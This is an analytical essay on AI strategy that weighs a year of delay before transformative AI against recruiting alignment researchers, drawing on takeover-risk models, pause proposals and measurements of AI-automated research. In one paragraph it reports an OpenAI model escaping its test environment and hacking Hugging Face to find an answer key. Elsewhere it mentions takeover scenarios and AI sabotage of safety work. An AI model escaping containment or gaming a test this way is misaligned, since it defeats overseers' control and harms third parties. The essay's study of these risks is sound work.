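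That comparison may undervalue early work. Work on basic concepts doesn't need advanced models, and if Nate Soares is right that it takes decades however many people do it, the years before 2023 were as useful as any others. Amodei's claim is most plausible for experiments on models, which now make up a large part of the field's work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argued that this would take many years of slowdown. He thinks a year or two is nowhere near enough for researchers to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems doing part of the research. Because the slowdown would need to last much longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would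 probably have to be international.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's first essay is about reducing the risk greatly, and Lifland's reply is about making it very small. In Gan's model, with compute frozen during the pause, pausing at the start of the takeoff period has these effects:

| Length of the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| None | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% |
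| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 3% |

Two years remove more than three quarters of the risk, which is a great reduction, but the remaining 18 per cent is not very small. The table can't show that either of them is right, because the 40 per cent is the AI Futures Project's guess and the later rows are derived from it, assuming that each extra year of research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Later years will remove a smaller proportion if researchers solve the easy problems first. If, as Soares suggests, the important work succeeds only after many years, the first years will remove less and the later ones more.

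People also disagree about how close a solution is. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and thinks stopping or pausing its development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because waiting would forgo its benefits. Lifland wants AI companies to pause their R&D as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei knows a lot about current models, but he also runs a company that would lose revenue in a long pause. The AI Futures Project doesn't have that financial interest, but it has argued publicly for slowing AI down and would find it awkward to conclude that a year was enough.

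Ryan Greenblatt, who works on the risk of misaligned AI, gives actual probabilities for different amounts of preparation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes what safety work might be possible with more or less political support:

| Plan | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|
| A | Ten years, with strong international cooperation |
| B | One to three years, secured by the US government |
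| C | Two to nine months, from a leading company using up its lead |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Spread over ten years, the difference of 68 percentage points averages about 7 points a year. But time doesn't account for all of the difference, because a world that can agree on a ten-year slowdown would also spend more on safety and take more care with each new model. If the first years remove the most risk, as in Gan's model, a year added to a plan that has only a few months is worth much more than 7 points, and a tenth year is worth less.

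Even 7 points is far more than the one percentage point used earlier to illustrate the value of a year. At 16 microdooms per career, a year that removes 7 points would be worth about 4,400 careers, and one that removes 35, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would be worth about 22,000. But these rates combine two different views of the risk. The figure of 16 microdooms is based on the assumption that even a field of 100,000 people could remove only 20 percentage points, which is inconsistent with a much smaller field removing 35 in a single year. Someone who thinks a year of research reduces the risk that much should also think that each researcher reduces it a lot. In Gan's model, where the same assumptions about learning determine both values, a recruit is worth about 100 microdooms instead of 16, and the rate falls to between 2,300 and 3,300 recruits for a year.

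## What else a year allows besides research

The exchange rates so far mostly count only the safety research done in an extra year. In that year, legislators can pass a law on AI testing, engineers can protect data centres against theft, and governments can negotiate an agreement. Officials and the public also get more experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Adding an alignment researcher speeds up hardly any of this.

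Some of the work takes a minimum amount of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a crash programme would need 6 to 18 months to set up data centres that the US and China could both monitor. He also expects society to change much more slowly than the technology. AI advisers may help people adapt, but people will still think "at 1x speed".

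In August 2026, the think tank IFP published a list of 23 preparatory measures for the US government. The list includes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would advise officials and AI companies. It also includes a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify, better defences against cyber and biological attacks, and joint guidelines with China. More money and staff would speed up many of these measures, but most of the staff would be engineers and officials, not alignment researchers.

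### The preparation term

To include this work, split the value of a year in two:

value of a year = research term + preparation term

Let *k* be the preparation term divided by the research term. If preparation in an extra year lowers the risk as much as the research does, *k* is 1 and the year is worth twice as much. A recruit who only does research is worth the same as before, so the exchange rate is multiplied by 1 + *k*. In a field of *N* people with *T* years left, it becomes

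exchange rate = (1 + *k*) × *N* ÷ (λ*T*)

The table uses 1,100 people and five years.

| *k* | Recruits equal to one year, λ = 0.5 | Recruits equal to one year, λ = 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 220 | 550 |
| 0 | 440 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 880 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 1,760 | 4,400 |

A campaign that recruits 50 people and brings TAI forward by two weeks does net harm if *k* is above about 2 at the higher λ, or above about 0.2 at the lower one. *k* is negative if the other things that happen during the year add risk. If *k* is below −1, they add more risk than the research removes, and the world is better off without the extra year.

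Some recruits do preparation themselves. Of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, about 500 are non-technical, and many of those work on policy. If the average recruit's preparation is worth a quarter as much as their research, a *k* of 1 multiplies the exchange rate by 1.6 instead of 2. If recruits contribute to research and preparation in the same proportion as a year does, the exchange rate doesn't change.

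Adding the two terms also assumes that each is useful without the other, which is doubtful. A good alignment method achieves little if companies don't adopt it, and a law can't require a method nobody has invented. Suppose instead that the chance of success is the product of two numbers, one for research and one for preparation. A year that improves each number by 2 per cent improves the chance by about 4 per cent. The formula still works for small changes, with *k* as the ratio of the two percentage improvements. A year of preparation is therefore worth most when preparation lags far behind research.

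Nobody has measured *k*. Forecasters could estimate the risk in three cases: no delay, a year's delay in which only safety research continues, and a year's delay in which everything else continues too. *k* would be the extra reduction in the third case divided by the reduction in the second. Existing estimates don't separate the effect of safety research from that of everything else. Greenblatt's ten-year plan combines extra time with strong international cooperation. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 per cent in the AI Futures Project's example to safety research. If half of the reduction in hazard came from preparation instead, *k* would be 1. Each recruit in Gan's model would then be worth roughly half as much, and the exchange rate would double.

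Role-playing exercises are another possible source of evidence. The AI Futures Project has run about 100, with players acting as governments and AI companies. About ten started with an informal agreement between the US and China to slow down, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But the agreement changed several things at once, and in many of the exercises a player decided whether the AIs were aligned.

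### Automated research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, comes closest to estimating the preparation term. It compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development. If automation comes by the end of 2027, a leading American company probably gets there first, AI improves very quickly, and no binding international agreement is in place. If it takes until 2035, governments and companies have had years to get used to AI, but China may have overtaken the US. If it takes until 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

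The note estimates how good the future would be in each case if AI doesn't take over. Two of its authors, Mia and Will, assume that a future close to the best possible one requires avoiding four failures:

- Fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.
- A pandemic, a great-power war or some other catastrophe does lasting damage.
- Too few people in power have values that would lead to a good future.
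- People settle on the wrong values too early, or can't reach good bargains with those who have different ones.

Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the earlier ones hadn't happened, and multiplied the four.

| Chance of avoiding the failure (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
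| Other catastrophes | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Poor values among those in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Wrong values or failed bargains | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more than if it comes in 2045. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 16 per cent, not 14. Correcting this lowers the top of the range to about 75 per cent.

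Mia's reasoning about power shows why the middle date does best. Mia puts the chance that the US gains a decisive advantage over every other country at 85 per cent in 2027 and 35 per cent in 2045. The chance that a small group then seizes control of the US falls from 22 to 7 per cent, because slower progress gives other people time to react. The risk of extreme concentration of power by this route therefore falls from about 19 per cent to about 2. But China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and Mia thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration about half the time, so the risk by that route rises from 5 to 25 per cent.

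The first row of the table, though, adds only 5 to 8 per cent to the value of the future between 2027 and 2035, about a fifth of the total gain. Most of the gain comes from the last two failures, where the guesses are least certain. These rows also partly reflect how many people hold power, since Will thinks that the fewer they are, the less likely it is that some of them have good values. The authors admit that 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

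For someone who counts permanent tyranny and similar outcomes as catastrophes, these figures give a crude value for *k*. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 50 per cent and a year of research raises it by one percentage point, that research makes the future 2 per cent better in expectation. Between 2027 and 2035, the value of a future without takeover rises by about 3.4 per cent a year on Mia's figures and 5.7 per cent on Will's. Dividing by 2 per cent gives a *k* of 1.7 or 2.9. Between 2035 and 2045, the value falls by about 5 per cent a year, so *k* is about −2.5 and each extra year does net harm. If a year of research raised the chance by 7 points, *k* would be 0.2 to 0.4 before 2035 and about −0.4 after it.

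Even this reads too much into the comparison, because the three worlds differ in more than the date. If automation takes until 2035 without anyone delaying it, AI is probably hard to improve and will probably also improve more slowly afterwards. A treaty that delays automation from 2027 to 2035 doesn't make AI harder to improve. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any effect of preparation on the risk of takeover, which Forethought thinks is lower on longer timelines.

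### What ten years could be for

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail a scenario in which the US and China deliberately delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five problems, which he ranked in order of importance: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorism with bioweapons or similar technology. Only the first is mainly a problem for alignment researchers.

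The two countries make the deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months while they set up verification. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of AI chips and bring them into monitored data centres. Companies would publish how they train their models so that rival companies and outside scientists could look for dangers. Conversations with customers would remain private.

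In the early 2030s, both countries together raise a limit on how capable AI can be, which gives regulators time to learn the job. In the middle of the decade, they pause again when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems do much of the remaining alignment research. Meanwhile, people decide what values AI should have, and governments pay citizens a dividend because only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. The economy roughly doubles every year, so the world changes quickly even though superintelligence is years away.

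Many of these steps have to happen in order. Inspectors can't check a data centre before engineers have built the monitoring equipment, and each country needs the inspections before it can trust the other to keep to the limit. Verification is fairly cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and that verification would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Paying for it earlier could save some of the six months, whereas hiring more alignment researchers would save very little.

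Even with Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. He worries most that regulators might approve a dangerous system, especially in the first years, when they have the least experience. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic makes the related objection that the plan makes computing visible to governments but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of the scenario's creators replied that letting countries settle disputes case by case would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but the value of the ten years depends heavily on those decisions.

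One of the role-playing exercises shows how several years could be wasted. The players limited the computing available for AI development but didn't require companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research advanced little. A new administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

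### How extra time could add risk

Support for a slowdown can fade before anyone has used the time well. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, until 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors don't find, though the AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let much smaller groups build powerful systems. Alexander therefore thinks the agreement has to achieve its aims within a decade or two. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, also continue during a delay.

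Rivals can use the time to catch up. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that the US would start with 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China with 8 per cent, but by 2040 under Plan A their shares would be 35 and 20 per cent. China would also have the published algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, which Davidson expects would lead to a global dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of China winning. Kokotajlo wants power over AI to spread across several countries, so part of what Davidson counts as a drawback is one of the plan's aims.

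Davidson's main objection is that Plan A restricts improvements in software but lets companies keep building data centres. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement fails, companies can use all of it for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes the explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rough guess of three times faster. The table shows how long a later explosion would take if one in 2030 would have taken a year.

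| Computing power, relative to 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 41 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even on the slower estimate, governments would have days or weeks to respond instead of a year. Davidson thinks this matters little to someone who already expects an uncontrolled explosion to be fatal. It matters a lot to someone who thinks today's shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion.

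The plan would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement broke down. The chips would have kill switches, and the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia while China built its own in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them. Davidson doubts that either government would destroy them. If the US broke the agreement, China would have to either race or respond in a way that destroyed most of both countries' economies, because the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots. Destroying the data centres would also leave China further behind, since the US would keep far more chips from before the deal than China would.

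Kokotajlo replies that the option should have serious downsides, so that governments use it only to prevent something worse. If a project doesn't frighten them enough to stop it, it is probably less dangerous than the race they would otherwise have had, and several years of research would have made everyone better prepared. This argument relies on governments judging the danger correctly, which is the part of the plan Kokotajlo trusts least.

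Davidson prefers to stop the growth of hardware first and let software improve slowly. Data centres take a long time to build, so a failed agreement wouldn't immediately cause a much faster race. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks a large stock of chips could make safety easier, because developers could use methods that need ten times as much computing.

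History offers little evidence about how serious this problem is. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for technologies that made a sudden leap after a pause because their inputs had kept improving, and concluded that there were none. Tonnage figures in a later discussion of the post seemed to show such a leap for the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for those of the other great powers. Very few technologies have had a comparable pause, so the lack of examples is weak evidence.

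According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limits on computing lead to rapid progress later only if they end suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would otherwise have been. If progress resumes at its old speed, a year's pause still leaves AI a year behind. The actual result would probably fall between full catch-up and none. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause helps less than it seems to from the claim that it does net harm. In the model, the first claim holds if hardware growth lowers *k* at all, but the second holds only if it pushes *k* below −1.

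### Planned and unplanned years

Whether hardware accumulates depends on what causes the delay. A chip shortage leaves no stock of unused chips, whereas a ban on large training runs may leave a large one. The cause also affects how much preparation people do. If TAI comes a year late because a new method fails, legislators and security engineers get more time, but companies spend the year racing as before and nobody organises the preparation.

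When governments agree on a delay, they can decide how to use it. IFP proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. The policy would then include preparation as well as delay. A required safety measure that slows a company down also gives society both the measure and more time.

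Preparation also depends on events, not just on time. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Afterwards, the AI Futures Project raised its probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut its probability for continuing at full speed from 30 to 20 per cent. If governments prepare mainly in response to incidents like this, an extra year gained by slowing AI down early adds little preparation, because it delays the incidents too. An extra year gained after a serious incident may be worth much more.

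The two weeks that might be lost to a recruitment campaign are unplanned, and they would probably come out of the years before governments are ready to act. A *k* between 0 and 1 seems a reasonable guess for time like this. In a field of 1,100 people with five years left, a year is then worth between 440 and 2,200 recruits, and two weeks between 17 and 84. For a year of agreed delay, *k* could be 3 or more if governments use it well, or below −1 if the agreement collapses after companies have built up a large stock of chips.

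## What waiting costs

If TAI goes well, it could cure diseases, raise incomes and help people avoid wars and pandemics. A year's delay postpones all of this. About 62 million people die every year, and TAI might have saved many of them. The exchange rates so far don't include these losses.

One way to account for the downsides of waiting is to estimate how much extra risk of catastrophe someone would accept to get TAI a year sooner. The net value of a year's delay is the risk it removes minus the risk they would accept. If the accepted risk is larger, the delay does more harm than good.

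Lost income is the easiest part to price. Suppose TAI would double everyone's consumption, so that with a year's delay each person loses one year of consumption at today's level. Jones used American regulators' figure for the value of a life, which equals 180 years of average consumption. By that standard, avoiding the loss justifies a risk of death of at most 0.6 per cent, and probably less, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have some. Lost lives are harder to value because the loss depends on how long people would otherwise have lived.

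### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to serve people alive today. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left, so 2.5 per cent of them die each year. A successful launch cuts the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone.

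If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years of life on average as long as the risk is below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that success would extend the average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years. If success extended it only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The main model also allows waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes. According to Bostrom's equations, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk, *P*, is falling by more than this amount per year:

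2.5% × (1 − *P*) − 0.07%

The loss from waiting a year is the chance of dying during that year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait. If the launch has a 20 per cent risk of failure, the loss is 1.9 percentage points. At 50 per cent it is 1.2 points, because people who die waiting have lost a smaller chance of a long life.

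The table gives some of the best delays, with and without a discount rate that makes each later year of life count for 3 per cent less.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk | Best delay | Best delay with discounting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

A few years of delay are enough when safety research is fast, but when it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves. Discounting favours longer delays because it reduces the value of the extra centuries much more than that of the next few decades. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the 11.3 years in the table fall to 6.7.

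Even after these delays, much of the risk remains. Without discounting, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19 per cent, whether it started at 50 or 80 per cent. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the model, a 19 per cent chance of extinction is therefore no worse than the certain death of 19 per cent of people, which is reasonable only if future generations don't matter.

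The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the actual number. The actual rate is about 0.8 per cent, because most people now alive are young enough to have a low risk of dying. Using that rate, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay, when the risk is 20 per cent, falls from 1.9 percentage points to about half a point. The difference narrows for longer delays, as today's population ages.

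People who are old or seriously ill would gain from an earlier launch, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan would be to skip the first five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. On this view, bringing AGI forward by two weeks is a benefit, so a recruitment campaign that does so helps both by adding researchers and by shortening the wait.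 Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### If future generations count too

Counting future lives gives a very different estimate of the harm from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the stars in our galactic supercluster could support 10²³ people. By that estimate, every second's delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. But extinction would lose all the potential lives, while a delay of a few years or decades would lose only a minute fraction, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year's delay is equivalent to adding less than a thousandth of a microdoom of extinction risk.

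This argument assumes that creating more happy lives is good and that those lives count equally whenever they occur. The later paper starts from the opposite premise and defers the question of future generations, so the two don't conflict. The 2003 essay had already pointed out that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

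The figure of 10 million years also depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after avoiding extinction once. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value in a paper that Harris (2023) summarises. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, with or without TAI, the future lasts 1,000 years on average, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of roughly ten years.

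### Barnett's objection

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that the 2003 reasoning suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed everyone would probably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy, so something that might also have value would replace humanity. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but thinks we should weigh it against the billions of people AI could help.

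A reader, Charlie Guthmann, replied that dying wouldn't make their values disappear, and that they would still prefer future beings not to be tortured. Barnett's argument therefore depends on the premise that a civilisation built by misaligned AI wouldn't be predictably much worse than a human one. Anyone who thinks the AI civilisation would contain little of value can still use the 2003 argument.

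Barnett also thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and a delay might only postpone an AI takeover that would happen anyway. On this view, effects on future people are too uncertain to guide a decision, even if future people matter as much as present people. But some distant effects are easier to predict than others. If everyone dies, humanity will still be extinct in a million years. We still don't know whether a delay would prevent extinction, or how good the alternative would be.

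Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but would reject a decade's delay to reduce it by one. The reduction he requires per year of delay is therefore somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points. He says nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during that decade. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die.

He also doubts that waiting makes AI much safer, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through widespread use. That worked because each early failure killed only a few people, and society could learn from it. Another reader, titotal, pointed out that if people learn to handle a technology as it spreads, faster progress gives them less time to adapt.

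### Greenblatt's price

Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a much more specific figure. All things considered, he would accept up to about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk to get powerful AI a year sooner. This is the most risk he would trade for speed, not an estimate of how much risk a year of delay would remove. His own figures for different levels of preparation imply that a year could remove far more.

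He was also describing a world in which the US government already takes strong action against misalignment and has delayed AI by many years. In that world, he thinks there is about a 1 per cent chance each year of an outside shock that could leave AI in worse hands. Without such shocks, he would accept a risk of only about 0.002 per cent to get the benefits a year earlier. Nearly all of the 0.1 per cent therefore comes from the danger of waiting. Someone who has already subtracted this danger when estimating the value of a year should use the 0.002 per cent figure to avoid counting it twice.

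### When standing still is dangerous

Waiting could be dangerous enough that faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Progress may raise that risk for a while, but faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. It therefore raises the chance of survival, provided the risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed, as it is if progress stops for ever at a level with some risk.

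They then let people give up consumption to buy safety. Richer people are willing to give up more, so the hazard can rise at first and fall later. In one example, the hazard has reached 0.1 per cent a year and is growing by 2 per cent a year. Jumping ahead ten years raises the probability of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent. Standing still for one year at that point would lower it by about 0.07 percentage points, close to Greenblatt's figure.

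The result applies to speeding up all technology together. Delaying AI alone is different, because vaccines and other protections can keep improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves as years pass, however fast technology advances. In that case, enough acceleration lowers the probability of survival to zero. Acceleration would pose the same problem for alignment research that takes a fixed number of years.

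Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is also weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology, as in Gan's step hazard. Speed makes no difference if each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, but slowing down can help if rushing adds risk. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technology but a weak one against delaying AI by a year.

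### The break-even point

Including the price of waiting changes the formula to

exchange rate = (risk removed by a year − price of a year) ÷ risk removed by a researcher

If the harm from a year's delay is equivalent to 0.1 percentage points of risk, the year is worth adding only if it lowers risk by more than that. The table assumes that each career removes 16 microdooms, so 0.1 points is equivalent to about 63 careers. The last column takes the harm from a year's delay from Bostrom's model at a risk of 20 per cent.

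| Risk removed by one more year | Careers, no price | Careers, price of 0.1 points | Careers, price of 1.9 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 1,900 | 1,800 | 700 |
| 1 point | 630 | 570 | −570 |
| 0.2 points | 130 | 63 | −1,100 |
| 0.11 points | 70 | 6 | −1,100 |
| 0.1 points | 63 | 0 | −1,100 |
| 0.05 points | 32 | −32 | −1,200 |

A rate of −570 means that losing a year does as much good as adding 570 researchers. At a rate of zero, a campaign that brings TAI forward needs no recruits to make up for the lost time. Near the break-even point, small errors have large effects. If waiting a year does as much harm as 0.1 points of risk, raising the risk it removes from 0.11 to 0.12 points doubles the exchange rate.

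For a field of 1,100 people with five years left, a year is worth 440 to 1,100 recruits if only research counts. At 16 microdooms per recruit, the year removes 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points of risk. Subtracting Greenblatt's estimate of the harm from a year's delay lowers the year's value only slightly, to between 380 and 1,040 recruits. Subtracting Bostrom's 1.9 points would make it negative. For a short delay, the half-point estimate based on actual death rates is better, even for someone who cares only about people now alive, and it leaves the year worth about 120 to 780 recruits. Two weeks are then worth 5 to 30 recruits, so a campaign that recruits 50 people but shortens timelines by two weeks still does more good than harm.

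## What changes when AI does the alignment research

The rates so far mostly assume that people do the safety research. AI systems may instead do most of it in the last months before the most dangerous systems arrive. An early recruit would then contribute a much smaller share of the total research, and far more research would get done in a month at the end than in a month now.

### An invented example

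Suppose TAI is three and a half years away. For the first three years, 1,100 people do all the safety research, which comes to 3,300 researcher-years. AI systems then take over, and for the last half-year they do as much work as 50,000 researchers, which adds 25,000 researcher-years. In this example, whose figures are invented, the three years of human work make up only 12 per cent of the total.

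Each month before automation contains 92 researcher-years of work, and each month during it contains 4,167, or 45 times as much. A recruit who works for the first three years adds 3 researcher-years. It therefore takes about 31 recruits to make up for losing a month before automation and about 1,390 to make up for losing a month during it.

The campaign that recruits 50 people and brings TAI forward by two weeks adds 150 researcher-years. If the two weeks are cut from the first three years, the field loses 42 researcher-years, and the campaign does more good than harm. If they are cut from the last half-year, the field loses about 1,920 researcher-years, nearly 13 times what the recruits add.

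The answer therefore depends on which period gets shorter. If automation and TAI both arrive two weeks early, AI systems still have half a year to do alignment research, and little is lost. If automation arrives on schedule but companies then reach TAI two weeks faster, the loss is large. An early campaign seems more likely to bring both dates forward, although any investment it attracts could also pay for chips that shorten the last half-year.

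### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises.

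IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. Claude may overrate its own contribution, but a constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise.

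METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

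If the acceleration compounds, the period of automated research could be very short. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If the last period in the example lasts two months instead of six, the AI systems do 8,300 researcher-years of work and the human share rises to 28 per cent. An extra month would then increase the AI systems' work by half.

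All these measurements cover AI research in general, not safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats it as an open question whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

### Which research speeds up first

A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to work out which AI would speed up tenfold first, safety research or capability research. The forecaster chose five areas of each and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers for work that AI could speed up more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas, and the final scores combine their ratings with the forecaster's. The table shows the average score across the five areas of each kind of research.

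| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour is scarcer than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

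Capability research generally scores higher than alignment research. The software that lets models act as agents (7.4) and more efficient training and inference (7.1) score highest, because progress in both is easy to measure. Alignment theory scores lowest (4.0), because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge. But tests for dangerous capabilities (5.9) and AI control (5.8), which aims to get safe work out of systems that might be misaligned, both score higher than improving the algorithms for a model's initial training (5.4), which needs a lot of compute.

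The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warned readers not to rely on it heavily. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, so the result depends on several less important ones. Raising the weight on scarce labour from 2.5 to about 5.4 would make the two sides equal.

One reader thought the scores for task length should favour safety. Once models can do week-long tasks, developers need tests at least that long to see whether a new model is better, whereas much safety research could still rely on short experiments. The forecaster deferred to the reader on task length but still thought clearer feedback would put capability research ahead.

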